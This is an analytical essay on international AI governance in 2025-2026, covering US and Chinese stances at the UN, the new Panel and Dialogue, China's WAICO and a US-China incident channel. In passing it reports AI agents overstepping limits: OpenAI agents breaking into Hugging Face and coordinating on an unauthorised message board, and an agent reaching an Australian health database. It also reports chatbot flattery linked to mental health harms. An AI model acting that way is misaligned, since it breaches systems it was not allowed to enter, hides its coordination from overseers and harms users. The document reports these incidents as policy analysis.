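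Kratsios offered American exports as an alternative to global governance. Under an executive order of July 2025, the US government would promote complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security tools and applications. He said allies and trading partners could use these to build their own "sovereign AI ecosystems". A country with no large data centre may gain more from such a deal than from a place at a two-day meeting in Geneva. However, it would depend on American companies for parts and updates, and on the American government for export licences. In the Action Plan, the White House also wanted partners to adopt US export controls and threatened pressure on those that undercut them. These conditions make "sovereign" a questionable description, though China's training programmes and open models can also create dependence.

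### Was anyone proposing centralized control?

Several speakers at that meeting did want regulation. Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that kill without human control. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international framework to regulate AI development and asked the Council to promote independent audits of AI systems. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted the UN to lead in building a system that would limit the power of a few countries and companies. Bengio supported international "red lines" and technical ways to verify compliance, as countries do with nuclear weapons.

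None of these four described a UN agency that would decide who may build AI. Panama came closest, but it cannot impose its wishes on the United States. Kratsios was rejecting efforts "by international bodies", and no UN body was yet attempting such control, although some governments wanted it.

His defenders could answer that objecting early makes sense because institutions often begin with speeches. The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 address to the General Assembly. But creating the agency also required a treaty, which the United States helped negotiate and chose to join. A discussion of AI could not have led to inspectors unless the United States had made a similar choice.

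### Trump's offer on biological weapons

A day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. He proposed an AI verification system that "everyone can trust" and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

The two speeches can be read as consistent, because a government can want better detection of secret weapons programmes and still refuse outside control of its technology companies. Trump wanted to use AI to enforce limits on weapons, while Kratsios opposed international limits on AI.

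For every country to trust the system, governments would have to agree on who trains it, what data it receives, how they test it and what happens after a false alarm. Such an agreement would set international rules for at least one AI system. The system would also need information from laboratories, which the United States has resisted sharing before. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection agreement for the same treaty, partly because inspections could expose military and commercial secrets. Trump's offer is compatible with Kratsios's remarks, but carrying it out would require more shared control than those remarks seem to allow.

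### The two positions in 2026

In February 2026, about a week after the United States forced a vote on the Panel's members, Kratsios clarified his earlier statement at an international AI summit in New Delhi: "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States nevertheless endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration, as did China. The administration could still accept a joint text on AI that created no authority over American companies.

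The Security Council returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, in its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and heard more specific proposals than before. The French foreign minister, who chaired, urged countries to write rules together within the UN (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language news report). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a shared system for reporting AI incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, an idea similar to Trump's offer the year before.

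Kratsios answered that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes his warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was slightly less absolute than his statement in New Delhi, because a warning about drift implies that some discussion is acceptable. Trump had been blunter the day before, when he told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

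Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that the administration and its allies are "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. This seems largely right about safety, since even the heads of leading American AI companies were asking for international standards. But other governments share some of the American doubts. President Javier Milei of Argentina warned that state control of AI would let governments limit what people may create, and Nigeria's vice president spoke against giving in to "paranoia". Russia wanted each country to decide its own controls. A government could hold any of these positions without opposing a UN panel.

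Fu Cong spoke for China at the same Council meeting. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), his statement again supported the UN as the main channel and asked for a greater voice for developing countries. Fu wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI risks. On military AI, he said that humans must always make the final decision. He also hoped that a global governance framework with broad consensus would be formed soon, whereas Ma had spoken a year earlier of building one "gradually". That suggests slightly more urgency, but Fu did not propose enforcement powers for the framework.

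In answer to the American export programme, he also said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, and that nobody should force it to take sides. In National Business Daily's *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026), another Chinese-language report, he links such "small circles" to attempts by certain major powers to monopolise technology and seek "digital hegemony". The principle would protect both countries that want to buy from the two superpowers and the market for Chinese AI.

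## What the two positions mean for a UN body

The new UN bodies have started work despite American opposition. The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the United States voted against appointing its members, and the Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva the following week.

### The Panel's first findings

The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the Security Council in 2025, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Their report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also documented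 links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter their users.

According to the Panel, the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. At that rate, capacity grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. The Panel acknowledges that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

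The shorter briefs help with this. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in September the Panel described how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The briefs planned in July were on other subjects (the environment, child safety and how well governance tools work), so the Panel seems able to take up new ones when events require it. But it has to rely on what companies and others publish or volunteer.

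The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the Panel's evidence. The findings can still help one side of a political argument. Governments that want safety rules can cite the passage on control methods, and poorer countries can use the figures on computing power to ask for a larger share of it.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The co-chairs had spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China's emphasis on development therefore has wide support among governments, but less among the other groups consulted.

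The United States stayed away from the launch but took part in July, sending an adviser rather than a minister. Katie Strickland, of the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (The Next Web, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Washington argued heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

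Taking part in the Dialogue fitted the White House's 2025 plan better than staying away had. It suggests that the administration saw some disadvantage in being absent while China took part, though it did not mean that the US had accepted the Dialogue's mandate.

In September, the co-chairs published an 18-page summary. They wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", but acknowledged that views differed on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. They found more common ground in some areas, including child protection. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) identifies the basic difficulty, which is that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept.

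The second session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, will be a harder test because governments are supposed to agree on common priorities. The new co-chairs come from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). If the United States sends an adviser again and declines to negotiate, the others can still agree on a text, but without the government with the most influence over the leading developers.

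### China's new organisation in Shanghai

While the UN bodies were starting up, China was building its own organization. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 as a way to narrow the technological gap between rich and poor countries, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva session ended.

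Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, China counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026), making China the first country to do so. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was still working to bring the organisation into operation, according to the Xinhua website (in Chinese).

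Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent organisation of governments, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Following those purposes does not make it part of the UN or answerable to the General Assembly. The RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions a power to inspect companies or impose rules on members.

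### Does WAICO support the UN or compete with it?

People who see WAICO as support for the UN can point to Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called the organisation a "natural development" of the initiative Xi Jinping launched in 2023. The UN also has little money for capacity-building, so another source of training and technology could help carry out what the Assembly has already asked for.

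However, Guterres said in the same speech that every nation needed a seat at the table, which describes the UN better than it describes WAICO. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business publication Caixin, describes the organisation as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. China proposed and hosts WAICO, and will probably have more influence there than in the Assembly, where it needs to win over many governments that do not depend on it. Analysts cited by The Next Web instead see WAICO as giving developing countries an alternative to Western frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act and the G7 process.

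At a closed discussion in July that Tanner and colleagues summarise, experts called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said that few African countries had joined. The claim about African membership seems wrong, since ten of the 29 original signatories were African. The criticism about commitments is stronger. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which is between seven and eight places a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77. China may do more for poorer countries by releasing models that anyone can download, which it can do without WAICO.

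Whether WAICO helps or harms the UN probably depends on the task. Few governments would object to extra training. Technical standards are more contentious, because China's Action Plan assigns much of that work to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. WAICO will strengthen the UN if it brings its members' proposals to the ITU, but if they adopt their own standards first, they could bypass the one forum where American and Chinese engineers both have a voice.

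WAICO also weakens China's claim to prefer the UN over smaller groups, though China can reply that any country may join. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. Participants in the July discussion worried that the two groups would split AI governance into two camps. Kazakhstan has joined both, so the split is not yet complete.

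### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

Washington and Beijing have also started to deal with each other directly. Their last official talks on AI were in May 2024, under Biden. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to begin a new dialogue between their governments. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without one. Xiao argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

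On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Less than a week later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for communicating about incidents and another round of talks in November. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government uses "AI".

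In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

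The two governments could agree on this without settling their dispute about the UN. Each still decides what to report, no third country has a vote, and no international official can examine a company. They also left out export controls, the subject most likely to stop the talks. The arrangement is efficient because the two countries together have about 90% of the computing power that the Panel counted. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. Rivals have long used such hotlines because both sides benefit from avoiding an accident.

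A hotline is useful only if someone knows when to call and what to do next. As late as 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

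The arrangement also excludes all other countries. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. Washington and Beijing have announced nothing that would entitle Australia to an alert about such an incident. A UN channel could include every country, but the two governments might share less through it because 191 other countries could see the information.

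### A UN AI agency, function by function

Suppose a group of states proposes a UN agency for AI with four jobs: to convene governments, assess the technology, build capacity in developing countries and inspect the companies that make the most advanced systems. Only inspection would need a treaty or the Security Council. The table applies each government's record to this proposal. "Inference" marks a cell that goes beyond what the government has said or voted for.

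| Function | China | United States under Biden | United States under Trump | Main loss without US support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Yes; it supports the Dialogue | Yes; it accepted the Compact | Takes part at a low level, but would probably oppose a permanent agency (inference) | Money and a government with authority over the leading companies |
| Assessment | Yes; it voted for the Panel's members | Yes, in an advisory role; it accepted the Compact | No; it voted against the Panel's members | Access to unreleased models and company data |
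| Capacity-building | Yes; it wrote a resolution on the subject | Yes; it sponsored that resolution | Perhaps some training, but it would prefer to promote American exports (inference) | Money, advanced chips and computing power |
| Inspection | Probably not of its own companies (inference) | Probably not; it relied on voluntary commitments (inference) | No; it rejects UN control over AI | Entry to the companies and enforcement by the Security Council |

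The change from Biden to Trump matters most for assessment and capacity-building. Biden's government would probably have argued about the details of both, whereas Trump's government rejects the UN's scientific body and offers exports in place of much of the aid. A different American president might still refuse inspections, but in a different tone. China would probably refuse them too, so American consent alone would not be enough.

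The financial loss is the easiest to estimate. Under the General Assembly's scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. If the agency received $100 million a year from that budget, the American share would be $22 million. If Washington refused to pay, the other members could cover the gap by each paying about 28% more. China would then owe almost $26 million and become the largest contributor, which Washington would presumably dislike.

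The United States already pays late, and in February 2026 UN officials said it owed more than $2 billion to the regular budget. Under the Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly once its debt reaches two full years of contributions, but there is no provision for collecting the money. Late payments could also leave the Panel short of money, because it has to work within the UN's existing resources. Donors could make up the difference, but if the Panel depended on a few of them, it would have to show that they had not influenced its conclusions.

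Access to American companies would be harder to replace. Even the US government mostly relies on their cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and a federal testing centre has separate agreements with five companies, according to Tanner and colleagues. A UN agency could ask for similar agreements. Some companies might be willing, since executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google joined a commission on AI that a UN agency helped launch in July.

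But those companies also need to stay on good terms with Washington. The US government had recently held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and several of its partners wanted assurances of continued access to American systems. An agency without such assurances could still test models whose weights anyone can download, including many Chinese ones. It would know least about the systems their makers keep private, which are often the most capable.

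Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an assessment body could rent what it needs for testing. Capacity-building needs more, particularly if developing countries want to train their own models. About a tenth of the computing power in the Panel's count is outside the United States and China, so a programme without American support would probably rely heavily on Chinese suppliers.

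An American veto would block Security Council enforcement. In September 2025, Russia questioned whether AI in general falls within the Council's mandate. France argued a year later that at least the most advanced systems do, because they make it easier to obtain knowledge that could help in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Even if the other members accept that argument, no permanent member is likely to let the Council send inspectors into its companies.

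### What a body could achieve without Washington

Supporters of a UN body can answer that it can do some of its work without US support. The Panel went ahead after the United States voted against it, and its findings are available to any government. Those findings can also affect the leading developers indirectly. If a large market such as the European Union uses them to write rules for products sold there, American companies have to comply or lose customers. International rules can also influence countries that never formally accept them. The United States has not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for instance, but it treats most of the convention's navigation rules as binding customary law.

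The law of the sea is a favourable example, however, because the American navy benefits from free navigation. AI rules that slowed American companies would be much less attractive to Washington. Regulators in large markets may also hesitate. The EU has just postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Rules on sales do not necessarily cover a model that a company uses only internally, even though the July incident began in a test environment. A UN body without the United States could inform other governments and help them coordinate, but it could not directly constrain the leading American developers.

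One expert at the July discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. The participants agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. They also doubted that the Assembly would achieve much in September without cooperation between Washington and Beijing on specific problems, such as incidents involving open models. The incident channel is a small step of that kind. The two governments could make it more useful to others by sending the Panel a summary of each serious incident, with commercial and military secrets removed. That would require no inspectors and no change in either government's position on who should govern AI.
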